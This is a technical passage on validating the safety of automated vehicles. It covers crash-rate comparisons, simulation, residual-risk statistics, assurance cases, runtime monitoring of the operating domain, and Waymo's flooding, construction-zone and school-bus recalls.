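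Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), of the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an American research body funded by insurers, independently compared Waymo's crash rate with that of human drivers in *Rise of the machines*. A major difficulty is that Waymo has to report scratches that an ordinary driver would never mention to the police. They therefore read the description of each incident and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported it. Over about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024, they counted 64 such crashes involving Waymo cars, or 1.28 per million miles. This was 68 per cent lower than the human rate of 4.06 (95 per cent confidence interval: 60 to 75 per cent).

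The comparison pools results from cities among which Waymo and human drivers divide their distance differently, which could have distorted the result. Weighting the human rates by where Waymo drove puts Waymo's crash rate about 67 per cent below the human rate, so the mix of cities made little difference. In individual cities, Waymo's rate was 76 per cent lower in Phoenix, 35 per cent lower in San Francisco and 3 per cent higher in Austin, though the Austin figure is based on two crashes.

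Where people drive within a city also affects the comparison. For San Francisco, Teoh and colleagues give a human rate of 1.27 injury crashes per million miles, while Waymo uses 6.71. Waymo adds an estimate of crashes not reported to the police and gives more weight to the busy districts where its taxis do most of their driving. Teoh and colleagues use the average for the whole urban area. The reduction in injury crashes is about 76 per cent with their figures and 90 per cent with Waymo's, though the two comparisons cover different periods.

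A study of insurance claims over 25.3 million driverless miles, summarised in *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026), also found 88 per cent fewer property damage claims and 92 per cent fewer bodily injury claims than with human drivers. Compared with recent human-driven models, which have better safety equipment, the reductions were 86 and 90 per cent.

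The figures for particular groups of road users are less certain. Teoh and colleagues found only three Waymo crashes involving cyclists, a rate 19 per cent above the human one. The confidence interval runs from 62 per cent below the human rate to 3.7 times that rate, so the true rate could be much lower or much higher than the human one. Waymo's longer record is more informative, with 9 crashes that injured cyclists, compared with the 65 that human drivers would have had.

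Conversely, a crash type can make up a larger share of the total even when its rate is lower. Front-to-rear collisions make up about half of Waymo's injury crashes but only about a sixth of those in the human benchmark, yet Waymo has 48 per cent fewer of them per mile. Their share is larger because the rates of other types, especially collisions at intersections, are lower by an even greater percentage. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) notes that a crash type becomes a smaller share of the total only if its rate falls by a larger percentage than the total rate does.

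Some of the reduction in injuries has little to do with driving skill. Teoh and colleagues found that 31 of the 64 Waymo cars were empty when they crashed, so fewer people could get hurt. Waymo answers that airbags deploy whether or not anyone is inside, and crashes with airbag deployments fell by about as much as crashes with injuries. This is a good answer, but it does not show how much the empty cars reduced injuries.

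A more serious limitation is that Waymo pools the data from all its software releases, because dividing the miles among them would leave too few for each. The crash record therefore shows that the company's way of developing and releasing software has worked so far, but it is weaker evidence about a version released last week. Waymo relies on tests and a safety case, not on the crash record, to decide whether a new version is ready.

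The results also do not carry over to other conditions or other systems. The cities get hardly any snow, so those miles provide almost no evidence about driving in it. Teoh and colleagues could calculate rates only for Waymo, because other companies published too little about their mileage. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested Autoware.Universe, an open-source driving system, in simulation and on a test track in Michigan. The system showed 6 of the 14 driving competencies tested and crashed about once every 330 miles, roughly a thousand times as often as an average human driver. With a crash rate that high, a few thousand miles are enough to show that a system is unsafe.

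### What simulation adds

A simulator can stage encounters that would be too dangerous or expensive in reality, and it can repeat them with small changes. According to TR 5469, it also lets testers introduce several faults at once and supplies the right answer for every case, since the software itself placed the person in the scene.

When harm is rare, skipping the uneventful journeys reduces testing the most. Suppose somebody runs onto a level crossing in front of the train on 1 in 100,000 journeys, and the detector may miss at most 1 in 1,000 of these people. The combined limit is 1 miss in 100 million journeys, which would take 300 million ordinary journeys to demonstrate. Simulating only the encounters takes 3,000 cases without a miss. But the team then has to know how often people run onto the crossing, because the simulations don't measure it. If it happens on 1 in 20,000 journeys,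 the risk is five times as high.

TR 5469 recommends testing unlikely events with severe consequences in proportion to their risk instead of their frequency. This helps testers find dangerous failures, but anyone estimating the failure rate in operation has to reweight the results.

Simulators can also replay accidents. Waymo reconstructed fatal crashes between human drivers in Chandler, Arizona, and substituted its software for one of the drivers. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started the conflict, and 82 per cent when it replaced the other driver. These results are useful evidence about the fatal mistakes human drivers make, but not about new kinds of crash that the software itself might cause, such as crashes caused by misreading a scene no human would misread.

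Testing in simulation depends on the simulator being realistic enough for the question being tested. TR 5469 recommends checking whether the tools suit the purpose of the test, can reveal the relevant faults, have correct code and calculations, and produce results that match reality. To check the match with reality, engineers can validate the models of the sensors, the vehicle and the surroundings separately and then together. They can also run the same scenarios physically and compare the results.

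The team should base the tolerance for simulator error on the safety margin. At 40 km/h on a flat, wet road, the delivery van stops only 0.3 metres short of a pedestrian at the limit of its detection range. If the simulated detection distance can be wrong by a metre, the team cannot confirm that margin in simulation, however many encounters it runs. It could improve the simulator, measure the detection distance on a track or lower the van's speed until the margin is larger than the error.

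A simulator that matches reality in ordinary scenes may not match it in the dangerous scenes for which teams most need simulation. Engineers cannot test the van by sending a real child in front of it, but they can use a moving dummy for the child's path, measure the tyres on a wet surface and compare real and simulated camera images of children standing safely beside the road. They still need physical tests for effects that the simulator may omit, such as hardware delays that add to the van's 0.3 seconds before braking.

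## Estimating what the specification left out

Testers can stage a situation on a track or in a simulator only if somebody has thought of it. The delivery van's team can send a dummy child into the road because everyone knows that children run into roads. The team also needs to estimate how often the van will meet dangerous situations that nobody has thought of.

ISO 21448 is the standard for road vehicle functions that can be unsafe even when nothing is broken. It divides scenarios into four areas, based on whether the developers know about a scenario and whether it makes the vehicle behave hazardously.

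| | Safe | Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Known | An adult crosses in front of the van on a dry day | A pedestrian crosses on a wet night while the van is doing 40 km/h |
| Unknown | A man crosses carrying a canoe, and the van happens to brake | A polished tanker reflects the empty road, and the van does not detect it |

A search can move a scenario from unknown to known. The team can then make it safe by improving the van or changing the operating domain, as it did by lowering the speed limit for wet nights. The main task is to shrink the unknown unsafe area. Its size depends on how often the van meets such scenarios, so one that occurs every week matters more than a thousand that each occur once in a million years.

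Residual risk is the risk that remains after all safety measures. *Is Scenario Generation Ready for SOTIF?* (2023) notes that ISO 21448, the standard for safety of the intended functionality (SOTIF), includes an evaluation of whether the likelihood of meeting an unknown hazardous scenario is "sufficiently small". The standard suggests 16 methods for evaluating the residual risk.

### Searching for missing situations

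ISO 21448 requires a systematic search for triggering conditions, which are circumstances that expose a weakness in the system, such as low sun that blinds a camera. Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues point out in *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025) that the standard does not limit the hazard analysis to the operational design domain. The van's team therefore has to consider frost and wet concrete even though its domain table excludes both.

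One way to search is to apply guide words to each function, a method engineers developed for chemical plants. For the function "report the position of every pedestrian", "no" suggests a missed person, "late" a person reported after the van can no longer stop, and "other than" a child reported as a bollard. The team then looks for possible causes of each deviation. The guide words make it hard to forget a type of failure, but the team still has to think of the causes. Because the team usually considers one deviation at a time, it can also miss accidents that require several small deviations together.

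Experts can work through a list of triggering conditions instead. *State of the Art Study of the Safety Argumentation Frameworks* (2023) sorts these into five groups: the environment, the infrastructure, communication and other interference, other road users, and the vehicle's own behaviour. Such a list helps people consider radio interference as well as rain. But it handles combinations badly, and the study describes dependencies between triggering conditions as an unresolved difficulty. In *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety*, Koopman gives an example in which every element is ordinary. A car at a stop sign should wait for a pedestrian leaning on the pole, then drive on. If the person is a road worker holding the pole, the car must wait until the worker turns the sign round.

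Records of human crashes contain dangers that no expert thought of, but they leave out most near misses and any mistake that only a machine would make.

Exploratory driving can find situations that are on no list and in no accident report. It finds common situations quickly but hardly ever finds rare ones. Depending on its recording rules, the van may also not save the video when it fails to detect somebody on the pavement and nothing happens. Developers can search the saved recordings for scenes with more perception errors than chance would explain, as in *Discovery of Perception Performance Limiting Triggering Conditions in Automated Driving* (2023). This can reveal an unknown condition if the recordings contain some trace of it.

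Whether a directed search works better than ordinary driving depends on where the fault is. Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues (2025), in *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing*, show this with a simple model. Suppose a fault makes the van fail in 1 of 10,000 encounters, always in the same one of 100 encounter types. The team can run 100 tests of each type or record 10,000 random encounters.

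| Frequency of the type with the fault | Chance of missing the fault with 100 tests per type | Chance of missing it with 10,000 random encounters |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 encounters | 0.003% | 37% |
| 1 in 2 encounters | 98% | 37% |

The directed search almost always finds a fault concentrated in a rare type, because it tests that type far more often than normal driving would. It usually misses a fault spread thinly through a common type, so a team needs both kinds of testing.

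### The Good–Turing estimate

A record of past surprises contains some information about future ones. Suppose the van's operator has recorded 1,000 hazardous encounters and sorted them into types, and 40 of the encounters belong to types that occurred only once. The Good–Turing estimate, which the statistician I. J. Good published in 1953 from an idea of Alan Turing's, gives the probability that the next encounter is of a new type:

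probability of a new type ≈ types seen exactly once ÷ encounters recorded = 40 ÷ 1,000 = 4%

The reason is that any of the 1,000 encounters could have come last. The last encounter would have been of a new type only if no other encounter in the record shared its type, and this is true of exactly 40 of them. If another 15 types occurred exactly twice, a standard approximation gives the estimate a 95 per cent range of about 2.4 to 5.6 per cent.

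The estimate requires three assumptions:

- **Stable conditions.** If a scooter hire company opens at the business park, the old record no longer represents the traffic.
- **Independent encounters.** Suppose 200 of the 1,000 encounters were with the same fallen branch on the same day. Counting the branch once leaves 801 encounters and 41 types seen once, which raises the estimate to 5.1 per cent.
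- **Consistent sorting.** If one analyst records "person with a bicycle" and another separates children from adults, the number of types seen once depends on who was working that day.

The estimate can depend more on how finely analysts sort the data than on the data themselves. In *Blind-Spot Mass*, Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh (2026) extend the idea from types that have never occurred to types with too few examples. They analysed 1,533 short recordings of two people wearing motion sensors. Sorting by activity gave 14 types, adding sensor tilt gave 44, and adding movement intensity gave 78. With a still finer division, about 95 per cent of the probability fell on types with fewer than five examples. They found a similar figure for 275 hospital admissions sorted by diagnosis.

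These percentages show how little data each type has when analysts sort finely, but they are not Good–Turing estimates. Pal and colleagues calculated them from the observed frequencies, which assign zero probability to any type that has not been observed. A rarely seen type is also not necessarily difficult. The van's team should define its types before counting, separating situations that require different abilities from the van, and report the result for both a coarser and a finer sorting.

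An estimated 4 per cent of the van's encounters involve new types, and it may handle some of them well. If it failed in 1 of 1,000 encounters of known types and in every encounter of a new type, its overall failure rate would be 0.96 × 0.1% + 4%, or about 4.1 per cent. Making it ten times better at the known types would only reduce this to 4.0 per cent. If the van also braked for any solid object, and this worked for nine out of ten new types, the rate would fall to 0.5 per cent. Nobody can measure that "nine out of ten" directly, but the team could approximate it by leaving some known types out of training and testing the van on them.

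### Koopman's heavy-tail argument

Developers of self-driving cars often test them by driving until something goes wrong, fixing it and driving on. Koopman argued in *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing* (2018) that this may never make the cars safe enough, because surprises may have a heavy-tailed distribution, in which a great many types are each very rare but together occur often.

The table compares two hypothetical fleets that start with the same rate of dangerous surprises. Each fleet drives 10 million km and encounters about 100 surprises, and its developers then fix every type they have seen.

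| | Short tail | Heavy tail |
|---|---|---|
| Types of surprise | 10 | 100,000 |
| Distance between surprises of one type | 1 million km | 10 billion km |
| Surprises per million km at first | 10 | 10 |
| Types found and fixed | 10 | About 100 |
| Surprises per million km afterwards | Almost 0 | 9.99 |

The second team has fixed ten times as many problems but reduced its risk by only a thousandth. If half the surprises came from each kind of tail, the rate would quickly fall from 10 to about 5 and then almost stop falling. A team that extrapolated from the early improvement would be much too optimistic. The Good–Turing estimate can distinguish the two kinds of tail, because almost none of the first fleet's 100 surprises would be of a type seen only once, while nearly all of the second fleet's would be.

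*Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment* (Koopman and Wagner, 2020) applies the argument to types of event that each happen, on average, once in 100 million miles. A team that has collected 100 million miles of data will not have encountered about 37 per cent of these types. If there are 1,000 such types, the ones it has not encountered together occur about once every 270,000 miles.

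Some evidence supports heavy tails. Zhao and colleagues cite a study of large IBM systems in which over 60 per cent of the faults would each cause a failure only about once in 5,000 years of operation. *Unveiling Uniform Shifted Power Law in Stochastic Human and Autonomous Driving Behavior* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2025) found that variation in the behaviour of both human drivers and automated vehicles follows a long-tailed distribution. Neither result shows how many types of dangerous surprise a particular vehicle will meet.

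The argument is weaker if one fix works for many types. Suppose the 100,000 types belong to 100 families of equal size, and a fix for one member works for the whole family. After 100 surprises, the team will have met about 63 families, and the rate will have fallen from 10 to 3.7 per million km. In the 2018 statement, Koopman accepts that generalising from observed data to classes of unusual situations will help. But a learned system may not generalise the way its developers hope. In the later essay, Koopman cites a March 2026 news report about a school district that tried without success to help Waymo train its cars to stop for school buses.

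Surprises can also be harmless. Waymo's cars must have met many situations that nobody listed, yet they have had far fewer injury crashes per mile than human drivers. So a heavy tail does not rule out an acceptable level of safety. Koopman agrees that developers don't have to catch every rare case, only enough of them for people to accept the remaining risk.

### Combining prior evidence with failure-free operation

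A failure-free record is rarely long enough to show on its own that serious failures are very rare. Engineers usually have other evidence, such as a verified backup system. Bayesian inference combines the two by starting with a probability for each possible failure rate and updating it with the test results. But nobody can justify a starting probability for every rate, and when testing produces few or no failures, the estimate depends heavily on those probabilities.

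Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, use conservative Bayesian inference, which asks for much less. The team states a target failure rate ε and its confidence θ that the system already meets it. The method then considers every set of starting probabilities that agrees with this statement and uses the one that gives the least favourable result. After n encounters without a failure, the confidence that the failure rate is no higher than a limit p is at least:

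θ(1 − ε)ⁿ ÷ [θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − p)ⁿ]

Suppose the van's team is 90 per cent confident that the van fails in at most 1 of 10,000 encounters, and wants to claim that it fails in at most 1 of 1,000. The remaining 10 per cent of doubt could apply to any higher rate. A clean test record would soon rule out a very high rate, because a van that bad would probably have failed early. A rate just above the claimed limit is the hardest to rule out, so the method assigns all the doubt to it. After 830 encounters without a failure, confidence in the claim rises from 90 to 95 per cent.

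| Confidence in the target before testing | Failure-free encounters needed for 95% confidence in the limit |
|---|---|
| 90% | 830 |
| 50% | 3,270 |
| 10% | 5,710 |

The ordinary test without prior evidence needs about 3,000, but its "95 per cent" means instead that a van at the limit would pass only 5 per cent of the time. In Zhao and colleagues' example for road deaths, Kalra and Paddock's figure of 275 million miles falls to 69 million with strong prior confidence and rises to 476 million with weak prior confidence.

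The method can allow a shorter test only if the team can justify the 90 per cent figure. Zhao and colleagues suggest asking what fraction of similar systems, verified in a similar way, later proved free of safety faults. Engineers may have such a record for a simple emergency stop built from conventional software, but they are much less likely to have one for a new neural network.

No amount of failure-free operation can justify a claim stricter than the original target. The van's team said nothing about rates below 1 in 10,000, so it could not claim 1 in 20,000 even after a billion encounters. A failure also increases the amount of operation needed. In one example with a single death, the conservative method needs 3.9 billion miles, compared with 1.15 billion for a calculation that treats all failure rates as equally likely at the start.

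The encounters must also arise as they do in operation. If the team stages 830 crossings with dummies from its own list, the formula still gives 95 per cent, but the result provides no evidence about polished tankers.

### Reusing evidence and measuring residual risk

Operators often want to apply an old record to new conditions. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026), in *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, consider a car that has driven through the winter without a failure and is about to drive in the summer. They assume 90 per cent confidence that summer is no more dangerous, because adverse scenarios make up 9 per cent of summer driving and 14 per cent of winter driving. In their example, 1,000 winter scenarios can replace only about 120 summer ones, and further winter driving adds less and less.

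This discount is sensible, but the 90 per cent itself may be too high. The comparison of 9 and 14 per cent covers only scenarios that somebody has classified as adverse. Summer may bring dangers that the classification omits, such as children playing near the road during the school holidays.

A failure log that lacks detail can also mislead. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) describes a safety monitor that either allows a planned manoeuvre or intervenes. In one example, the monitor fails four times in 50,000 decisions, missing two dangers and intervening unnecessarily twice. A less detailed log would show only the total number of failures. Salako and Muhammad found that even attempts to use such a log cautiously can produce dangerously optimistic claims. Recording the type of failure is difficult,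 however, because once the car has braked, nobody can observe what would have happened otherwise. Analysts have to reconstruct it, and the paper's calculations do not include the uncertainty in that step.

Simulation raises a similar problem. In a worked example by Zhao and colleagues from 2025, a car has 17 near misses in 500 road scenarios (3.4 per cent) and 45 in 2,000 simulated ones (2.25 per cent). The developers want 95 per cent confidence that the two estimates agree to within 2 percentage points, but they reach only 83 per cent. This check is much less useful when failures are very rare, because both samples will probably contain none, and a simulator that omits the dangerous cases can then appear to match the road perfectly.

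Betschinske and colleagues reviewed ten ways to reduce the road testing needed to measure residual risk, including Bayesian statistics, simulation and splitting a hazard into its trigger and the system's response. They concluded that all ten have substantial shortcomings and that none can fully replace road testing. They acknowledge that they rated the methods using their own judgement. The car supplier Continental funded the work.

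### Recording the remaining doubt

An assurance case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Developers naturally fill it with reasons to believe the claim. Salako and Muhammad mention an approach called Assurance 2.0, which also requires explicit treatment of defeaters, or reasons why the claim might be false despite the evidence. For the van, the list might include these invented entries:

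| Doubt | Evidence so far | Response |
|---|---|---|
| The van will meet new types of hazardous encounter | About 4% of encounters, with a range of 2.4 to 5.6% | Count new types every month |
| Analysts may have sorted the encounters too coarsely | A finer sorting gives 9% | Report both figures |
| The prior confidence of 90% may be too high | Two earlier vans with similar software | Also report the result for 50% |
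| Summer may bring dangers that winter did not | None | Run only two vans until September |
| The same people wrote the hazard list and the tests | None | Have another team repeat the hazard analysis |

Each entry needs the name of the person who accepted the doubt and a result that would reopen the question, such as new types rising above 6 per cent of encounters. The last entry in the table concerns the kind of misleading arguments that Poddey and colleagues describe. They add that some errors escape both the tests and any monitoring of the developers' assumptions, and are discovered only through an unacceptable loss. Since the team cannot list such errors in the assurance case, it can instead state there what it will do when something happens that the argument cannot explain.

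A case should also show which numbers are missing. *When and How Severely* (2026) sets out an argument for a driving model under sensor noise. In each of six scenarios, the noise must stay below a limit, and severe errors must stay within a budget. A single noise limit for all six would have been too strict for four of them. The argument lists its evidence and assumptions and explicitly excludes the acceptable risk at release from its scope, so a reviewer can see that somebody still has to set it.

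Rueß and Burton suggest that developers can stop reducing doubt once they are "as certain as reasonably possible", by analogy with the British rule for risk. They do not define "reasonably", but the van's list makes the choice more concrete. A second hazard analysis might take two weeks of work, while measuring the share of new types to within half a percentage point would take years of driving.

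Koopman and Wagner accept that cars will go into service before anyone can be highly confident about their safety. They would allow release if the evidence gives reason to expect acceptable safety and the developer commits to reducing the uncertainty during operation. This position is realistic, but releasing cars on these terms exposes other road users to a risk that the developer cannot yet measure well. Koopman and Wagner therefore reject the argument that developers can set a low safety target at first because later updates will fix the problems.

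## Monitoring the boundary and correcting it after release

If cars go into service before anyone can be highly confident that they are safe, as Koopman and Wagner expect, somebody has to watch how they behave in service. A runtime monitor does part of this work by checking, during operation, whether the system is still inside its operating domain. The delivery van's monitor would compare current conditions with the domain table and start a fallback manoeuvre when they no longer match it. The operator also has to look for failures that the monitor misses, and then correct the van, the monitor or the table.

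### How a monitor detects an exit

The simplest monitor compares instrument readings with the limits in the table. If the table requires at least 3 °C and the van's thermometer shows 2 °C, the van is outside its domain. If the van stopped when rain rose above 5 mm per hour and resumed when it fell below 5 mm, rain varying between 4.9 and 5.1 mm would make it stop and start repeatedly, so the team might let it resume only after ten minutes below 4 mm. The monitor must also treat a missing reading as an exit from the domain, because a broken thermometer provides no evidence that the road is free of ice.

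Another kind of monitor measures how far the current state is from the data the developers used for training or testing. The kernel method of Christensen and colleagues does this with a measure called affinity. For camera images, software can compare the network's internal description of an image, a long list of numbers, with those of the training images. These measures detect unfamiliarity, which is only loosely related to danger. For example, SMIRK's anomaly detector rejected a road worker whom the network had correctly detected, because the worker looked unfamiliar. A monitor could also miss black ice, which can look almost exactly like the wet roads in the training images.

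Some conditions, such as worn lane markings or a temporary sign, have no instrument to measure them, so a monitor has to recognise them from images. Developers could train a recogniser for each condition, but they would need labelled images of each one and more training whenever the domain changed. *Operating Within the Operational Design Domain* (Ünal, Dierend and colleagues, 2026) therefore tested whether general vision-language models could recognise such conditions without special training.

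### Vision-language models as domain sensors

The researchers, from Volkswagen and partner organisations, collected ten images for each of 232 conditions, or 2,320 in all. The conditions are 27 kinds of traffic sign, 55 road markings, 96 features of the scenery, 12 kinds of weather and 42 "trigger conditions", such as a sign that is hard to read. The researchers left out pedestrians and vehicles because specialised detectors already find them. Each image had one label, and a model succeeded if it reported that label. The test therefore measured recall (the share of labelled conditions that a model found) but not false alarms.

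The wording of the instructions made a large difference. The table shows some of the results for OpenAI's GPT-4o.

| Instructions | Recall |
|---|---|
| Choose from one list of all the conditions | 0.40 |
| Choose, then check the answer against the image | 0.36 |
| Identify the type of road, then choose conditions that fit it | 0.22 |
| Five separate requests, each for one group of conditions | 0.59 |
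| Five separate requests with step-by-step criteria | 0.73 |

Identifying the road first did badly because an early mistake carried over into later answers. A model that mistakes a city street for a motorway may no longer consider a zebra crossing. The most successful instructions were long, at about 24,500 tokens (word fragments) per image, and required the model to process each image five times. That may be acceptable for checking the weather once a minute, but it is far too slow and expensive for processing ten images a second.

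With those instructions, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro reached a recall of 0.73, GPT-4o 0.72, Meta's Llama 4 Maverick 0.67 and the smaller open model Molmo-72B 0.45. The ranking varied by group. Maverick did best on weather, with 0.77 against Gemini's 0.69, but that is a difference of only about ten of the 120 weather images.

Ünal and colleagues consider a recall of 0.73 too low for a model to serve as a car's only domain sensor. They recommend these models for work that people can check, such as examining a route before any car drives it. All four models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones are considerably more capable, so the scores are a poor guide to what a team could achieve now. The test was also easier than real driving, because the researchers chose clear images of each condition, mostly taken in daylight. The van may have to recognise ice through a dirty lens on a wet night.

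A second test, which did count false reports, used Mapillary Vistas, an existing collection of street images with fewer and more common types of object. For every 1,000 objects present, Gemini would find 977 and report about 400 that were not there, while GPT-4o would find 922 and report about 200 that were not there. Ünal and colleagues prefer GPT-4o because a false report can make a car stop for no reason, which is dangerous in dense traffic. But Gemini would find 55 more objects while making about 200 more false reports, and whether that is better depends on how harmful a missed object is compared with a false report.

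### False alarms and missed exits

Suppose the van makes 100,000 trips and leaves its domain on 2,000 of them. If it keeps driving, 1 in 200 of those 2,000 trips ends in a collision. The van stops once for every alarm, and stopping can also cause a collision. The table uses invented figures to compare three settings of the same monitor. The last two columns give the expected collisions if 1 stop in 2,000 causes one, and if 1 stop in 10,000 does.

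| Setting | Missed exits | False alarms | Collisions, riskier stops | Collisions, safer stops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitive | 100 | 4,900 | 3.9 | 1.2 |
| Medium | 400 | 980 | 3.3 | 2.3 |
| Insensitive | 1,000 | 98 | 5.5 | 5.1 |
| No monitor | 2,000 | 0 | 10.0 | 10.0 |

When stopping is riskier, the medium setting is best, because the sensitive one makes the van stop 6,800 times. If the team adds lay-bys where the van can wait clear of traffic, the sensitive setting is best. The team therefore can't choose the monitor's threshold until it knows how safe the fallback is.

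Another drawback of the sensitive setting, not shown in the table, is that about 72 per cent of its alarms are false. A remote operator who sees that many false alarms may start dismissing the real ones.

Frequent checks make false alarms more likely. If each check has a 1 in 10,000 chance of a false alarm and the errors are independent, ten checks a second produce an average of 3.6 false alarms an hour. To reduce these, the monitor could wait until its readings have agreed for half a second, but at 40 km/h the van travels 5.6 metres in that time. The delay is harmless for rain, which builds up over minutes, but it could matter a great deal at the edge of a flooded dip.

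### Slowing, stopping and handing over

The mildest fallback is to slow down, which can bring a vehicle back inside its domain unless the condition is dangerous at any speed. In the earlier example, rain above 5 mm per hour put the van outside its domain at 40 km/h but not at 34 km/h.

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car came to a flooded stretch of a road with a 40 mph (64 km/h) limit. It detected that the water might be too deep to cross and slowed down, but wrongly drove on. Waymo described the event in a recall filing, which the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) published as *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026). The same day, Waymo began using weather controls and map changes to keep its cars away from faster roads at times and places with a higher risk of flooding. This interim measure covered 3,791 vehicles while the company developed a final remedy.

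Stopping is often safer, but how safe it is depends on where the vehicle stops. Suppose a car stops in its lane just beyond a bend, where drivers behind can see only 80 metres ahead. A driver doing 110 km/h who takes 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes at 6 m/s² needs 124 metres to stop, and would hit the car at about 82 km/h. In the business park, a driver doing 40 km/h needs 27 metres, so the same stop would usually be harmless.

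Pulling off the road avoids this danger, but the system must still be able to find a free place to stop, and a sensor problem may be the reason it is stopping. If fog has blinded the van's camera, the van can't use it to look for a lay-by. The van could store the location of the last free one it passed, or slow down early enough to stop before the fog gets that thick.

Handing over to a person takes time. At 110 km/h, a driver who needs ten seconds to put down a phone and understand the situation travels 306 metres before responding. A driverless vehicle can instead stop and send a question to a remote assistant, but the result depends on the question, the pictures and the assistant's attention. In Austin, as described below, a Waymo car that had correctly stopped for a school bus drove on after an assistant gave it a wrong answer.

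It is safest to detect before a trip that a system would leave its boundary. Ünal and colleagues note that the system should refuse to start in unsuitable conditions, and that developers should remove unsuitable roads from its network.

### Conditions a monitor cannot detect

A model limited to 232 labels cannot identify a condition outside them. The team could have it generate a free description instead, which might mention a smooth grey surface with boards around it, but the van's software would still need a basis for treating that surface as wet concrete. An alarm based on distance from known data might go off, but it might also go off for a newly painted warehouse.

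Other conditions, such as school holidays or worn brakes on the lorry ahead, can be named, but no sensor detects them. Sometimes the operator can get the information from a school calendar, a weather service or a roadworks notice.

Waymo's cars had trouble with freeway construction zones, a well-known driving condition. According to the company's filing, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), cars in Phoenix failed to recognise ramp closure signs and drove past them into planned construction zones six times in April 2026. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes under construction. The software had failed to recognise the zone, had given more weight to avoiding other hazards, or both. Waymo restricted freeway driving while it worked on a fix, and began to lift the restriction on 25 June. The new software recognised construction zones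 better, gave them higher priority and slowed the cars when they might be in one. Waymo also changed its operations to identify planned closures better.

These measures did not solve the problem. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports eight further incidents in closed lanes between 1 October and 6 November, and three more on 9 November. A day later, a car tried to overtake police officers who were slowing traffic with a rolling roadblock, and drove briefly onto the shoulder. A list of planned closures could not have included that roadblock. Nobody was hurt in the lane incidents, but California banned Waymo's driverless cars from its freeways, and the company then stopped freeway trips nationwide. That restriction is more dependable than the June correction because it works whether or not a car recognises a cone, but it removes freeways from the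 service entirely.

This kind of monitor also checks only conditions, not the system's behaviour. A car can make a serious mistake on a dry street in good light, even when every condition in its domain table is met. To find such mistakes, the operator has to review recordings, complaints, traffic tickets and near misses.

### Drift and reassessment

After release, traffic, roads and rules can change until the evidence gathered before release no longer describes them. Engineers call this drift. Suppose the van's team has added e-scooters to the domain table. The detector misses 0.2 per cent of pedestrians and 3 per cent of e-scooter riders. The riders make up 2 per cent of encounters, so the overall miss rate is 0.26 per cent. If a hire company opens nearby and their share rises to 6 per cent, the overall miss rate rises to 0.37 per cent without any change to the software.

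Counting misses would reveal this very slowly. In 500 encounters the team would expect 1.3 misses before the change and 1.8 afterwards, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. But the number of scooters would rise from about 10 to about 30, far more than chance would explain. So operators should track how often each kind of situation occurs as well as how often the system fails. The detector may miscount the scooters, so a person should also count them in a sample of recordings.

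Changes to the system can also invalidate old evidence. The rule of thumb is to find every statement in the assurance case that relied on the old data or component, and to repeat the work that supported it.

| Change | What the old evidence no longer supports | New work |
|---|---|---|
| Retraining with more images of scooters | Miss rates for every group | Repeat all the detector tests, not only those with scooters |
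| New labelling instructions | The meaning of a correct answer | Relabel the test set and repeat the tests |
| A thermal camera instead of the old one | The list of conditions that matter | Repeat the domain analysis, then collect new data |
| A new row in the domain table | Nothing about the old conditions | Test the new condition alone and in combination with the others |
| More scooters, with the same software | The proportions in the test set | Reweight the old results and check whether there are enough scooter cases |
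| New software for predicting other road users | Every decision that uses the predictions | Test those decisions, including ones that worked before |

The first row follows from the non-separability described in TR 5469, since retraining can change the model's output for any input. The last row is easy to overlook because a change in one component may cause a failure in another.

Teams often release new software to a few vehicles first. This catches frequent faults but can miss rare ones. A fault that appears twice a week across a whole fleet would appear about once in ten weeks in a trial on 5 per cent of the vehicles. Staged tests on a track or in simulation would find it much sooner, if somebody thought to include the situation that triggers it.

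### The school bus violations in Austin and Atlanta

In 2025 a change to Waymo's prediction software altered how its cars behaved around school buses. When an American school bus stops to let children on or off, it flashes red lights and swings out a sign on its side, called a stop arm. Drivers in Texas must then stop and stay stopped.

On 22 September 2025, a driverless Waymo in Atlanta approached a stopped school bus from a side street. The car stopped, then drove round the front of the bus near children who were getting off, and continued past the stop arm on the other side. This account comes from NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), which opened the regulator's first investigation on 17 October. Waymo's cars were then covering about two million miles a week, and NHTSA thought it highly likely that there had been other such incidents.

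Waymo explained the cause in its recall filing of 10 December, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). Its cars have a function that keeps them from blocking priority vehicles, including school buses. A software release dated 20 August, which reached most of the fleet in mid-September, changed how the cars predicted what other road users intended. After that, the software sometimes calculated that a car waiting for a school bus was blocking the bus or another priority vehicle, and the car drove on to clear the road. The function had not caused this behaviour before the release.

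Waymo's engineers found the fault in October, while investigating a rise in such events. The company installed a correction in all affected cars between 5 and 17 November. On 2 December its safety board decided to file a recall, after also considering how often human drivers pass school buses illegally. The recall covered 3,067 vehicles and required no further work on them. Waymo knew of no collisions related to the fault. It knew of 12 related traffic citations, all between 25 September and 14 November.

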